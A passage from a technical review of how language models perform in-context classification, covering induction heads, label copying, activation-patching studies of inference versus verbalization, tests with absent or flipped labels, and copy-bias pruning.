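Gao and Gao found that sixteen Llama heads with high scores on a generic induction test kept the readers' attention on the first token. Removing these heads raised the margin by about a nat. Yang and colleagues saw the opposite effect when they removed induction heads from Llama2-70B. The two experiments differ in model size, labels, number of heads removed and how the heads were selected, so they don't contradict each other. But they make it risky to infer what a head does from the name "induction head".

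Gao and Gao also wrongly predicted that fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations would strengthen the brakes, because the pull of the last label does more harm in those prompts. The brakes barely changed, but the model came to depend about three times as much on its readers, whether the fine-tuning prompts had many demonstrations or few. The account covers only two-way choices, mostly with arbitrary labels. When the labels are meaningful, part of the margin comes from outside the circuit.

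### An earlier version of the idea

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, had already proposed that some heads use their search and key vectors to compare the query with the demonstrations, and their value vectors to copy labels. They began with a small example in GPT-2 Large, in which words about liking had the label "bar" and numbers had the label "foo". In one head, the value vector at a "bar" token decoded to words such as "BAR" and "Barron", while the key vector there decoded to words such as "kisses", "love" and "happiness", which reflect the demonstration's class.

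They then tested Llama-7B and GPT-J, both older models, on five datasets with "foo" and "bar" as labels. In each model they found six heads that promote "foo" and six that promote "bar". They report that removing these heads cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%.

That average includes only the queries whose correct label the removed heads promoted. Removing Llama-7B's "foo" heads cut its accuracy from 86% to almost zero when "foo" was correct, but raised it from 89% to 99% when "bar" was correct. The model answered "bar" nearly every time, which would give about 50% accuracy on a balanced set of queries. The ablation shows that these heads promote a particular label, but not that they choose it by similarity.

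A model could also have answered every query in the main experiment correctly by repeating the most recent label, because the last two demonstrations always had the same class as the query. Yu and Ananiadou tried other orders too and found that accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation across orders of 22 to 42 percentage points in Llama-7B, depending on the dataset. Removing the effect of position from the selected heads reduced this variation by 23% in Llama-7B and 11% in GPT-J.

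Their proposal closely resembles the mechanism Gao and Gao later found, but their own accuracy results can't distinguish matching from a preference for the latest label. Gao and Gao's experiments avoid this problem by changing the class of one sentence while keeping the order and all the labels the same.

### Copying names also happens late

Late layers also seem to write answers when a model only has to copy a name, so the depth at which a label word appears may not be a clue to how the model arrived at it. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, prompts that state a person's name, such as "Einstein", and then ask for it. The task doesn't require the model to classify the name.

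In one test, the model could read the name only within a window of eight, ten or twelve consecutive layers. It often produced the name when the window was in the second half of the model, but never when it was in the first half. The best twelve-layer windows restored almost all of the model's success. Two groups of layers were most useful, one around layer 20 and one near the end, with a less useful stretch around layer 24. Blocking attention to the name in the same two groups also caused the most failures. The layers that can read a name therefore overlap broadly with those that read labels in Qwen3-4B. The match isn't exact, because layer 24 contains some of the most important heads for reading labels.

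The early layers still affected what the late ones copied. He and colleagues prevented the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but let the final position attend to it directly. Almost half of the answers then referred to the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". On two of the five prompt formats, the model often gave a wrong name or no name, because the final position attended much less to the name. Letting the other words attend to the name in just layers 5 and 6 substantially improved exact copying on both formats.

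Most of these other words didn't hold the name. When the final position could read them but not the name, the model almost always failed. The other words seem to have helped the model find the name and reproduce it exactly. So even in a pure copying task, the copied word arrives late and earlier processing helps select it.

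## Does the model reach its answer before it finds the label word?

On most of the tasks researchers have tested, the model reaches its answer before it finds the label word. In the middle layers, the hidden state at the final position already holds the query's class in a form that works with different label words, and the label itself becomes dominant several layers later. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, proposed this order and tested it by activation patching. They call building the answer "inference" and turning it into one of the prompt's labels "verbalization", and they propose that inference doesn't depend on the labels. A model judging whether one sentence follows from another would then build the same answer whether the demonstrations used "true" and "false" or "cat" and "dog".

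### One run's answer in another run's words

The test uses two runs of the same model. In the source run, the demonstrations are labelled "true" or "false", the query's second sentence follows from its first, and the model answers "true". In the receiving run, "cat" replaces "true" and "dog" replaces "false". The query is a different pair of sentences in which the second doesn't follow from the first, and the model answers "dog". Tao and colleagues took the source run's hidden state at the last token after a given layer, put it in the same place in the receiving run, and ran the remaining layers.

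| Output after the patch | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| "dog" | Later layers still took the answer from the receiving run's own query |
| "cat" | The transferred state held the source's answer, and later layers found the receiving prompt's word for it |
| "true" | The transferred state already held the source's label |

"Cat" is the informative output because neither run would have produced it alone. The source prompt doesn't contain the word, and the receiving query calls for "dog". Blind copying also doesn't explain the switch from "dog" to "cat".

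In Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, patching at layers 1 to 17 had little effect, and the model mostly still answered "dog". At layers 18 to 20, the output changed to the expected word in at least 70% of cases for nearly all the sets of label words. From layer 21 to layer 27, the output gradually shifted to the source's own word, "true". When both runs used "true" and "false", patching still produced the expected word up to layer 27, because a transferred label and a transferred answer then give the same output.

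The patches went in only one direction, from runs with ordinary labels to runs with other labels. They show that a "cat"/"dog" run can use an answer built under "true" and "false", but not that it builds such an answer itself. Tao and colleagues also found some evidence that it does. They trained a linear classifier at each layer of Gemma-7B to predict the answer from hidden states in "true"/"false" runs, then tested it on runs with other labels. It was accurate at layers 15 to 20 but no better than chance in the last eight layers. So runs with different labels represent the answer similarly before their hidden states diverge.

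### What the boundaries between layers mean

It would be easy to conclude that Gemma-7B has no answer before layer 18 and no label before layer 21. A simple calculation shows why neither follows. Suppose that the model gathers evidence about the query over many layers, adding up to +1 for the source's query and −1 for the receiving one. If the source run has gathered a share $f$ of its evidence by the patched layer, and the receiving run's later layers add the remaining share from their own query, the total is

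$$f - (1 - f) = 2f - 1$$

This is positive only when $f$ is greater than one half. So a patch at a layer where the model has gathered 40% of the evidence would fail, even though the state already leans towards the right answer.

The same reasoning applies to the label. If the source run has already written a share $g$ of its label's score, "true" gets $g$ and "cat" gets $1 - g$, so "cat" scores higher until $g$ reaches one half. A logit lens might show "true" well before then. The calculation assumes that later layers add what they would have added without the patch, which is only roughly right. But it shows that inference and verbalization can overlap even when the patches work in a narrow band of three layers.

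### Four models and five datasets

Tao and colleagues repeated the test on three more models. They used MultiNLI, as in the Gemma-7B example, along with two other inference datasets (RTE and ANLI), film reviews from IMDb, and news articles on four topics from AGNews. The table gives the approximate layers at which patching produced the expected word.

| Model | Layers | MultiNLI, "cat"/"dog" | IMDb, "cat"/"dog" | AGNews, digits 1–4 |
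|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 18–20 | 18–20 | 18–19 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32 | 15–19 | 17 | 17–18 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 24–29 | 24–27 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 34–52 | 39–52 | 35–47 |

Within each model, the band starts at nearly the same layer on every dataset, as one would expect if the model finishes judging the query at a fairly fixed depth. The end of the band varies more and depends partly on the labels. On IMDb, patching in Mistral worked up to layer 24 when the receiving labels were "good" and "bad", but only at layer 17 with "cat" and "dog". A likely reason is that the model can link a favourable verdict to "good" through the word's meaning, but can link it to "cat" only through the demonstrations. Meaning can't be the whole explanation, because on RTE the band in Llama-3.1-70B ended at layer 39 with "cat" and "dog" but at layer 52 with "foo" and "bar".

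The results mostly come from prompts on which the models did well. Tao and colleagues generally required an accuracy above 70%, and chose the prompt format and the number of demonstrations to reach it. They didn't patch the two smaller models on ANLI, where these models did badly with unfamiliar labels. They selected for accuracy rather than for successful patches, and the patterns were similar but fainter in the weaker cases they tested. Still, a model that classifies poorly may not have an answer for patching to transfer.

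They also don't claim that the first step is logical inference. The model might classify a pair of sentences by how many words they share, and the patch would transfer that classification just as well.

AGNews gave messier results. With some labels the success rate fell earlier than on the two-class tasks, and in Gemma-2-27B the band shrank to a single layer when the labels were letters or digits. In many of the failures the model answered with the source's own label word, as on the other datasets, but it also produced words that were labels in neither prompt. For example, it sometimes answered "science" or "technology" when the source's label was "sci/tech", and "politics" when the label was "world".

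These errors support one half of the proposal, because the transferred state evidently carried the topic's meaning. The model could express that meaning in a word that neither set of demonstrations used as a label. But the later layers didn't reliably convert it into the receiving prompt's label, which complicates the other half. Tao and colleagues suggest that with four classes, verbalization either starts earlier or is more easily disturbed.

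### Verbalization can itself be copying

The model has to get "cat" from the prompt, as it does with any arbitrary label. The patch replaces only the state at the last position, so later attention heads can still read the labels in the receiving run's demonstrations. If these heads compare the transferred class with the class stored at each label, they will copy "cat". The successful patches are evidence against copying without classification, but they fit matched copying well.

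Gao and Gao traced this process in Qwen3-4B, where two heads write the query's class and later heads search for matching labels. For each later head, they computed the direction at the final position that would make the head attend more to labels of one class. Together, these directions accounted for 64% of the two heads' output (measured as squared length), compared with 4% for the same number of random directions. So the two heads write the class largely in a form that later heads can use to search the prompt.

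The two heads affect the answer almost entirely through this search. When Gao and Gao held the search vectors of layers 24 to 35 at their original values, patching the two heads lost 93% of its effect. When they held the late MLPs fixed instead, the effect grew from 0.53 to 0.66 nats, so those MLPs normally reduce the effect.

The division between the steps is less clear in the other two models. In SmolLM3-3B, more heads contribute to writing the query's class. In Llama-3.2-3B, changing the query takes effect through attention in layers 10 to 27, while the heads that read labels are in layers 14 to 27, so the model seems to still be computing the class in some of the layers where it is already reading labels. Because these experiments exchanged activations between prompts with the same labels, they trace the two steps in newer models but don't test again whether the answer is independent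 of its label.

### Could the receiving model be solving the task again?

The most serious objection to the patching test is that the transferred state may hold a copy of the source's query, not an answer. By layer 18, the last position could have collected information from the two sentences. The receiving model could then use that information to compute the answer in its remaining layers and output "cat". The output would be the same even if the source run hadn't finished the task by layer 18.

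Tao and colleagues raise this objection themselves and tried to answer it by changing the task instead of the labels. The receiving run always judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, with "true" and "false" as labels. The source run used the same kind of sentence pairs and the same labels, but for one of four other tasks:

- telling government documents from fiction
- telling government documents from telephone conversations
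- detecting negation in the second sentence
- checking whether every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first

If the state carried only the sentences, the receiving model would determine whether one follows from the other. Its answer would match the source task's answer only by chance, which Tao and colleagues put at 50%. In all but one case, in Mistral, the match rate rose well above 50% before the layers where label patching stopped working. Tao and colleagues conclude that the model had already done the source task by then.

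They call this weaker evidence than the label experiment because it is hard to control what else changes when the source run performs a different task, and because the success rates varied in size and in the layer at which they peaked. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, the band started at layer 34 for negation and word overlap but at layers 40 and 41 for the two tasks about the source of a text. The smaller models also performed some tasks poorly. Gemma-7B scored 59% on negation and 58% on word overlap, so it often had no correct answer to transfer.

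The experiment is also less decisive because models may use shortcuts on the negation and overlap tasks, which is partly why Tao and colleagues chose them. For example, sentences that share all their words are more likely to follow from one another. A receiving model that worked out its own answer from the sentences could therefore agree with the source more than half the time on those tasks. The two tasks about the source of a text are less affected by this problem.

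The transferred state could also carry the source's task along with its sentences. Function vectors show that an intervention at the last position can transfer a task. In that case, the receiving model would finish the source's task in its later layers, and the success rate would still be high. The experiment rules out a state that contains only the input, but not one that contains both the input and the task.

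In Gemma-7B, the linear classifier that worked across label words could tell whether one sentence follows from another at about the layers where patching succeeds. A linear classifier would probably struggle to do this if the hidden state held only the content of the two sentences. The result therefore makes it less likely that the hidden state is just a copy of the input, with the answer still to be computed. It doesn't show that later layers use the class the classifier found.

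### "False" where no demonstration has that label

To address this question, Yang and colleagues replaced the ordinary labels with symbols and decoded Llama2-70B's hidden states again. In SNLI, "true" became "@", "maybe" became "#" and "false" became "!". In SST-2, "negative" became "@" and "positive" became "#". The table gives the main label-related words in the resulting lists.

| Layer (of 80) | SNLI | SST-2 |
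|---|---|---|
| 24 | False | no label words |
| 25 | False | positive |
| 26 | not listed | negative |
| 41 | not listed | @, disappoint |
| 42 | not listed | negative, # |
| 45 | False, @, #, neutral | not listed |
| 78 | false, False, @, # | negative, positive, neutral |
| 79 | false, True, !, # | positive, neutral |
| 80 | !, # | positive, disappoint |

On both datasets, the ordinary words appear before the symbols, by 21 layers on SNLI and 16 on SST-2. A head that copies the demonstrations' labels can supply only symbols, so neither blind nor matched copying can explain the early "False" or "positive".

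The SNLI result is the stronger of the two. "False" comes first in the list at layers 24 and 25, which suggests that it matches the direction of greatest variation, and it appears again at layers 44 to 46. It is easier to see at this depth than the label words were with ordinary labels. On SST-2, "positive" and "negative" are each one word among ten, alongside fragments such as "endi" and "rott", and neither is in the lists for layers 40 and 41.

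However, the model could have taken these words from the template instead of from a judgement about the query. Every SST-2 sentence is followed by "Sentiment:", which by itself suggests "positive" and "negative". The SNLI template introduces the two statements with "The question is" and "The answer is", and an answer may well be true or false. Centring removes the template's effect only where it is the same for every query. The lists also don't show whether the direction that decodes to "False" separates false statements from true ones.

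Other evidence makes a judgement more likely than a mere association. When Sun and colleagues used digits as labels, the component that decoded to negative sentiment also pushed the model towards the digit for negative reviews. On the inference datasets, Tao and colleagues' patches worked without any wording about questions and answers, because the templates said only "Sentence 1" and "Sentence 2", sometimes followed by "Label". No single experiment combines these advantages, which come from tests on different models.

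On SNLI, both the ordinary label words and the symbols are in the lists up to layer 79, and only symbols remain at layer 80. On SST-2, the last three layers show sentiment words but neither "@" nor "#". Yang and colleagues describe this as competition between the original labels and their replacements, and suggest that it helps explain why accuracy is lower with symbols. As a result, "positive" can be the clearest word in the last layer's hidden states even when the correct answer is "#".

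### Weaker support and a partial challenge from 2026

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) appears to show a model reaching its answer before the label. Liu gave Llama-3.2-1B descriptions of dogs after eight demonstrations all labelled "cat". At layers 9 to 11 of 16, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" almost every time, but by layer 14 it never did. Liu concludes that the model works out the correct answer and then overrides it.

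The measurement can't support that conclusion, because it covers only descriptions of dogs. If those middle layers favoured "dog" whatever the description said, the score would also be close to 100%. The comparison with balanced demonstrations also casts doubt on the conclusion. The score there was almost 100% in the middle layers too, but it ended at 49%, about the level of guessing, although nothing in those demonstrations should have made the model override a correct answer. Scoring descriptions of cats at the same layers would show whether the lens was detecting a judgement about the description or a preference for one word.

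*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support for this order on a different task, in which demonstrations pair descriptions with labels. Corrupting the demonstrations mainly implicated heads in layers 17 to 40, while corrupting the query implicated later ones. This fits the idea that the model first works out what the demonstrations have in common and then applies it to the query. The experiment doesn't test whether the answer is independent of the label words.

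Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, argue that models store output templates spread over the demonstrations rather than an abstract task, which seems to conflict with the two-step account. They tried to transfer tasks, such as capitalising or repeating a word, from one prompt to another in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Replacing the state at a single position never transferred the task at any of the 28 layers. Replacing the states of all the demonstrations' output tokens at layer 8 transferred it in 94% of cases for the best-studied pair of tasks, but the average over all 56 pairs was only 16.7%. Adding a full stop to the capitalised word prevented transfer.

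The failure at single positions is consistent with the earlier patches because the two experiments patched different activations. Cheng and Zhang patched the last token of the demonstrations or the first token of the query, while Tao and colleagues patched the final token, where the model gives its answer. Cheng and Zhang also averaged the activations over ten source prompts, which would blur the answer to any one query. Their experiment tests where a model stores the task. That could well be in many places, even if the answer to a particular query later gathers at one.

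One of their results even fits the two-step account. Transfer worked in 95% to 100% of cases between two versions of a sentiment task that differed only in their labels, "positive" and "negative" in one and "good" and "bad" in the other. To succeed, the model had to use the other version's labels and still pick the right one for the query. The replacement states came from other prompts, so they couldn't have contained the answer for that query. The model must therefore have determined the query's sentiment separately from which words to use.

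## What happens when the right answer is not in the prompt?

Language models often give the right label even when no demonstration contains it. They can't have copied the label in these cases, so copying can't be the whole explanation, at least when the labels are ordinary words. The labels in the prompt still seem to make the model more likely to reply with the right kind of word, but they also bias it towards the words shown, all of which are wrong.

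Suppose the demonstrations label one person a singer, another a politician and a third a writer, and the query is a tennis player, whose correct label is "athlete". Blind copying can only raise the three labels in the prompt, and matched copying has no matching demonstration to copy from, so both would score 0%. Priming might extend to related words and make "athlete" a candidate, but it wouldn't put "athlete" ahead of "scientist". To answer correctly, the model has to use information about the player that it learned in training. The test only works with meaningful labels, since a model can get an arbitrary label only from the prompt.

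### Famous people and their professions

Yang and colleagues ran this test on the names of 180 famous people, 30 for each of six professions: actor, politician, singer, scientist, writer and athlete. They kept 90 names for testing and put four demonstrations of the form "Taylor Swift is a: singer" before each one. None of the four had the same profession as the test name. For comparison, they also used prompts in which at least one demonstration did.

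Llama2-70B scored 57.78% when the right label was absent from the prompt and 78.89% when it was present. A model that only copied labels would have scored zero in the first condition, so Llama2-70B must have produced all 52 correct answers there some other way. It probably recalled most of them, since it learned in training who these people are. A sceptic could fairly object that recalling a fact takes less work than judging a review.

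Wording may explain part of the 21-point gap between the conditions. Only the exact label counts as correct, so "physicist" would be marked wrong when the label is "scientist". A demonstration labelled "scientist" shows the model which word to use.

Yang and colleagues then again removed induction heads (those that attend most to the labels) and previous-token heads. The last column of the table comes from ordinary prompts, where they also removed random heads as a control.

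| Model | Label present | Label absent | Absent, no induction heads | Absent, no previous-token heads | Points lost to random removal, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 78.89% | 57.78% | 37.78% | 1.11% | 1.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 83.33% | 61.11% | 26.67% | 16.67% | 3.2 |
| Llama2-13B | 67.78% | 52.22% | 0% | 0% | 1.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 83.33% | 68.89% | 6.67% | 15.56% | 28.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 72.22% | 54.44% | 3.33% | 1.11% | 27.0 |
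| Gemma-7B | 75.56% | 50.00% | 25.56% | 26.67% | 38.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 73.33% | 60.00% | 0% | 0% | 29.7 |

Removing the induction heads lowered accuracy by at least 20 points in all seven models, even though every label the heads could copy was wrong. If they only copied labels, removing them should have done no harm. Some of the drop may be general damage, since removing random heads also badly hurts four of the models and the famous-people test has no such control. Llama2-13B is the clearest case, because removing random heads barely affected it on ordinary prompts, but removing the induction heads on the famous-people test reduced its accuracy to zero.

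Only the results for the two 70-billion-parameter models support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that previous-token heads matter more than induction heads when the label is absent, the reverse of the usual order. In Llama3-8B the induction heads matter more, and in the other four models the two results are tied or differ by one or two names.

The induction heads may determine what kind of word the model answers with. A head that attends to "singer" and "politician" could raise the probability of profession words in general, so that the model continues "is a:" with a profession rather than "famous". Without such heads, the model might output an unrelated word, as Llama2-70B seems to have done on ordinary prompts. The accuracy figures can't confirm this, because a model that repeated one of the wrong labels would also score zero. We would need to count how many of the answers were professions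 to distinguish the two failures.

Removing the induction heads also disrupted the alignment between the hidden states and the labels. This doesn't necessarily mean that the heads were pushing the model towards right answers that weren't in the prompt, because blind copying can produce alignment too, as in the two-label toy model. With these prompts, blind copying would sometimes raise "singer" for athletes and "athlete" for singers. The alignment measures that ignore sign would count this as alignment, even though every push was in the wrong direction.

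### Three steps, and the routes around them

In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho and colleagues describe three steps. The model encodes each text at the colon before its label, merges that encoding with the label, and then retrieves and copies the labels whose texts resemble the query. These steps amount to the matched copying that Gao and Gao traced with arbitrary labels.

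To test the first step, Cho and colleagues compared the hidden states with the output of a separate model designed to represent the meaning of sentences. For each of 512 texts, they found its 64 nearest neighbours according to each model and measured the overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|N_1(x) \cap N_2(x)|}{64}$$

Two unrelated models would agree on about 12.5% of neighbours. At the colon, the overlap rose over roughly the first 28 of Llama 3 70B's 80 layers and then stayed high. At layer 34, a classifier that assigned each hidden state to the class with the nearest average reached 84.27% accuracy, compared with 66.19% for the model's own answers. The comparison is uneven because the classifier had 256 labelled examples and the model had four. Still, the class could be read from the hidden states at layer 34, and the model didn't fully use that information in its answers.

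The third step can't supply a label that isn't in the prompt. Cho and colleagues describe other routes that operate alongside it. Several copies of the circuit can run in parallel, but they all depend on finding a label. The final colon can also read from earlier colons, where the model has already made predictions about the demonstrations. Blocking this route lowered performance by at most 1.56 points on ordinary prompts. Only the last route can readily produce an absent label, because the encoded query passes straight to the output step and the model names the class with a word it already associates with that class.

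Demonstrations can help even when none of their labels is the right answer, as one example shows. Cho and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B three demonstrations pairing names with professions, none of them "athlete", and then the query "Michael Jordan". At layer 31, where label reading is strongest, little of the final position's attention went to the labels and most went to the first token of the prompt. But the probability of "athlete" was 1.00, up from 0.89 without demonstrations. Even without them, the probabilities of the four professions listed added up to one, so the demonstrations helped the model choose between professions and not only reply with one. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the three-step circuit doesn't explain this improvement.

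### When the labels shown do harm

Cho and colleagues used a larger set of prompts from six classification datasets, mostly about sentiment and topics, and kept only those whose demonstrations lacked the query's correct label. In these prompts, the demonstration labels hurt more than they helped.

| Condition | Llama 3 8B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 50.65% | 60.99% |
| Four demonstrations, right label absent | 33.43% | 27.41% |
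| Same, but the final position can't read the labels | 56.38% | 56.67% |

This looks like the opposite of the famous-people result, although both tests included Llama 3 8B. Preventing the model from reading the labels raised its accuracy by 23 points in this test, while removing its label-reading heads lowered its accuracy by 62 points in the famous-people test.

The difference in scoring could explain much of this, since Cho and colleagues compare only the allowed labels, while Yang and colleagues compare the whole vocabulary. Suppose the right answer is "athlete", and that without the label-reading heads "athlete" scores 2, "singer" scores 1 and an unrelated word scores 3. Suppose also that the heads add 2 to the score of every profession, plus an extra amount to "singer" because it is in the prompt.

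| Extra push for "singer" | Answer with the heads | Without them, whole vocabulary | Without them, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | athlete | unrelated word | athlete |
| 1.5 | singer | unrelated word | athlete |

In the first row, removing the heads hurts performance if any word in the vocabulary is a candidate answer. In the second, removing them helps if only the labels are candidates. The same heads could therefore produce both results. The tests also differ because removing a head eliminates everything it does, whereas Cho and colleagues blocked a single connection. In their two-class datasets, all four demonstrations also had the same wrong label, which probably influences the model more than a mixture of professions does.

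The effect of reading labels also depends on which layers read them. In Llama 3 8B, blocking label reading in the first three quarters of the layers raised accuracy by only 5.40 points, compared with 22.95 for all layers. Reading in the last quarter alone can therefore cause most of the accuracy loss. On ordinary prompts, where reading labels helps, blocking it in the first half of the layers lowered accuracy by 10.03 points, about as much as blocking it in all of them, so reading only in the second half didn't help. In this model, useful reading seems to begin early, while late reading seems to bias the answer towards whichever labels are present.

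In a further test, Cho and colleagues blocked the colon in each demonstration from attending to that demonstration's text. When the right label was also absent from the prompt, accuracy fell to about 2%. They suggest that the colons then looked alike, so the final colon matched the earlier ones and the model copied the wrong labels that followed them. An induction head that matched only the colon would also copy those labels.

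### Working out which attribute the prompt asks for

A famous person has a profession, a nationality and an age, and the demonstrations indicate which one to report. In *Beyond the Induction Circuit*, published in March 2025, Hakaze Cho and Naoya Inoue, who also worked on the three-step circuit, call this resolving the query into the required attribute. They studied the process in tiny transformers trained on artificial data.

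Each input is a sum of 16 attribute vectors:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{16} U_j a_j$$

Each $a_j$ lies near one of 16 cluster centres, and the matrix $U_j$ gives each attribute its own set of dimensions. Each task is to determine which cluster one attribute belongs to. The four tasks in each group share the same 16 labels, so the labels alone don't identify the attribute.

One demonstration is usually enough to identify the attribute. The correct attribute always has the value that the label names, while each of the other three has that value by chance one time in 16. In $(15/16)^3$, or 82%, of cases, a single demonstration therefore leaves only one candidate. This fits the finding that further demonstrations barely improved accuracy.

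Even a transformer with one layer and one attention head did clearly better than chance. A model with two layers and eight heads did much better, after a sudden improvement during training. Before the improvement, its final position drew mostly on the demonstrations' inputs. Afterwards it drew mostly on a label, although none of the labels in the prompt that 趙 and 井之上 inspected was the right answer. Attention to a label can therefore help a model produce a different label. They call this "generalized induction" and leave open how it works.

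The one-layer model could also prime labels that weren't in the prompt. When the researchers blanked out the inputs and kept the labels, the model made all 16 labels in the set they came from more likely. It had learned in training which labels go together. If large models group profession words in a similar way, reading "singer" and "politician" could make "athlete" more likely, as the famous-people results suggest.

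The models could resolve only attributes they had learned. When the researchers drew new cluster centres after training, accuracy fell to near chance. The main accuracy figures also include prompts that contained the right label by chance. This should happen in about 23% of prompts with four demonstrations, so the figures don't measure accuracy only on prompts where the right label is absent.

### Repeating an answer when a new one is needed

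Some models fail this test by repeating an answer from the demonstrations. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) define a copying error as a wrong answer that matches one of the answers in the demonstrations. For example, in the prompt "New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →", the numbers count vowels and the right answer is 3, so answering 1 or 2 is a copying error.

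The definition doesn't work well for classification, because when both labels are in the prompt, choosing the wrong one always counts as a copying error, whatever caused it. It is more informative for the tasks on which Ali and colleagues counted these errors, which were writing letters in lowercase, forming plurals and adding "-ing" to verbs. A random mistake on those tasks would seldom match a demonstrated answer, but most of the errors did. They tested GPT-2 Small, BLOOM-560M and OPT-1.3B, which are all small, old models.

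To repair the models, Ali and colleagues collected vowel-counting prompts that didn't contain the right answer and produced copying errors. They increased each neuron from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up its effect on the gap in probability between the demonstrated answers and the right one. They then set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. They used vowel-counting accuracy to choose which layer to prune and how much of it, between 1% and 10%, and made no further adjustments for other tasks.

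| Model and task | Demonstrations | Before | After | Random pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, antonyms | 4 | 11% | 25% | 13% |
| GPT-2 Small, capital letters | 1 | 24% | 53% | 34% |
| OPT-350M, capital letters | 1 | 24% | 51% | 23% |
| OPT-350M, antonyms | 4 | 29% | 33% | 27% |

Pruning neurons found on vowel counting thus affected quite different tasks, and the gains were larger than those from random pruning. Copying had evidently hidden some of these models' ability. But GPT-2 Small still got three quarters of the antonyms wrong, so copying was only part of its problem. With four demonstrations, its accuracy on capital cities stayed at 25%, as expected if it didn't know the other capitals. A few results got slightly worse.

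In the transformers, the pruned neurons are in MLP layers, so they can't copy an answer from a demonstration themselves. They may strengthen an answer that attention heads have already copied, or affect what those heads read.

### Computed answers also appear late

He et al. found that a copied name can appear late in a model, and so can a number that the model has to compute. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two very large open-weight models, questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The answer is 80, and the question contains neither 80 nor the two atomic numbers that add up to it. They inserted meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. Filler gives the model more positions to compute in, and it raised accuracy on these sums from 27.3%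 to 35.6% for Kimi K2 and from 21.1% to 24.1% for DeepSeek V3.

They then applied the logit lens to DeepSeek V3 at the filler positions. The first number appeared at the early positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were still readable but the sum was missing. This contrast is partly a result of sorting the examples by whether the answer was right, since a model must raise the right sum's score at some point to output it. The order is more informative, because the sum appears after the numbers it depends on.

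Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information stored at the filler positions by transplanting the keys and values at those positions from one run into another. They used 500 pairs of simpler questions, such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" The two questions in each pair added the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, the transplant moved the first run's answer from rank 96 to rank 11 among the second run's possible outputs. The second run gave that answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of the cases where only the first run had originally been right. The change to the first run's answer may often have been incomplete because the model could still use the second question to recompute the original answer.

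The same thing happened with systems of equations, where the model had to compute the intermediate value from the prompt instead of recalling it. The transplant moved the other run's answer from rank 236 to rank 15, but the model gave that answer in only 6.4% of cases.

A more selective transplant linked the effect to the numbers found with the lens. In sums of two facts, replacing all the filler positions moved the other run's answer up 70 places. Replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was most often readable moved it up 65, while replacing the other 41 moved it up 12.

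## What happens when the demonstrations contradict the words' meaning?

When the demonstrations use labels against their ordinary meaning, they push a model toward one answer while the ordinary meaning pushes it toward another. In the small open models where researchers have measured both effects, they are about equally strong, so neither reliably determines the answer.

Flipping the labels creates this conflict. In the film prompt, the two complaints would be labelled "positive" and the compliment "negative". The query, "I would gladly see it again", is still praise, so the correct label is "negative" according to the demonstrations but "positive" in ordinary English. The model has to recognise the praise to give either answer for the right reason. Flipping the labels therefore tests whether the model takes its word for the query's class from the matching demonstrations or from ordinary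 English, not whether it copies or computes the answer.

Researchers usually still count the ordinary label as correct when the demonstrations flip the labels. A model that ignored the flip would keep its normal accuracy, and one that followed it perfectly would fall from, say, 90% to 10%. A score near 50% is ambiguous because the model could be guessing, or it could be strongly influenced by both the words' usual meaning and the demonstrations, and follow each half the time.

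### How far demonstrations can override a word

In the best-known test, Wei, Lu and colleagues (*Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, 2023) flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels on six two-class datasets, with 16 demonstrations per class. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% accuracy with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped, so it mostly followed the demonstrations. Small models barely changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override word meaning.

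They also compared Google's PaLM models with versions fine-tuned on tasks phrased as instructions. With all labels flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while the tuned versions never fell below chance. Yet the same tuning improved accuracy with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points in the smallest model. The tuning seems to have strengthened the influence of both the demonstrations and the words' meaning, but meaning more. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on arbitrary labels, called symbol tuning, restored the ability to follow flipped labels. Symbol-tuned models did this much better than instruction-tuned models of the same size, even though their fine-tuning data contained no flipped labels.

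Kossen and colleagues dispute the claims about both small and large models. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models with every number of demonstrations that fits in the input. Small models changed their predictions when the labels were flipped. Large models predicted the flipped labels better than chance, but with less certainty than ordinary labels, and the difference levelled off with more demonstrations. On SST-2, flipping the labels raised the entropy of the predictions by 0.17 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 0.52 in the 7-billion one. Assuming natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.52 corresponds to a split of about 79% to 21% between two labels, so the smaller model was often far from sure.

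Models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than ordinary ones but faster than flipped ones. An instruction explaining the flip helped at first, but made no difference once there were many demonstrations. When the labels switched between ordinary and flipped halfway through the prompt, predictions leaned towards the later mapping. Kossen and colleagues conclude that demonstrations can't fully overcome preferences from training. That is somewhat stronger than their evidence supports, because the plateau occurred within these models' input limits, and much longer prompts might change the result.

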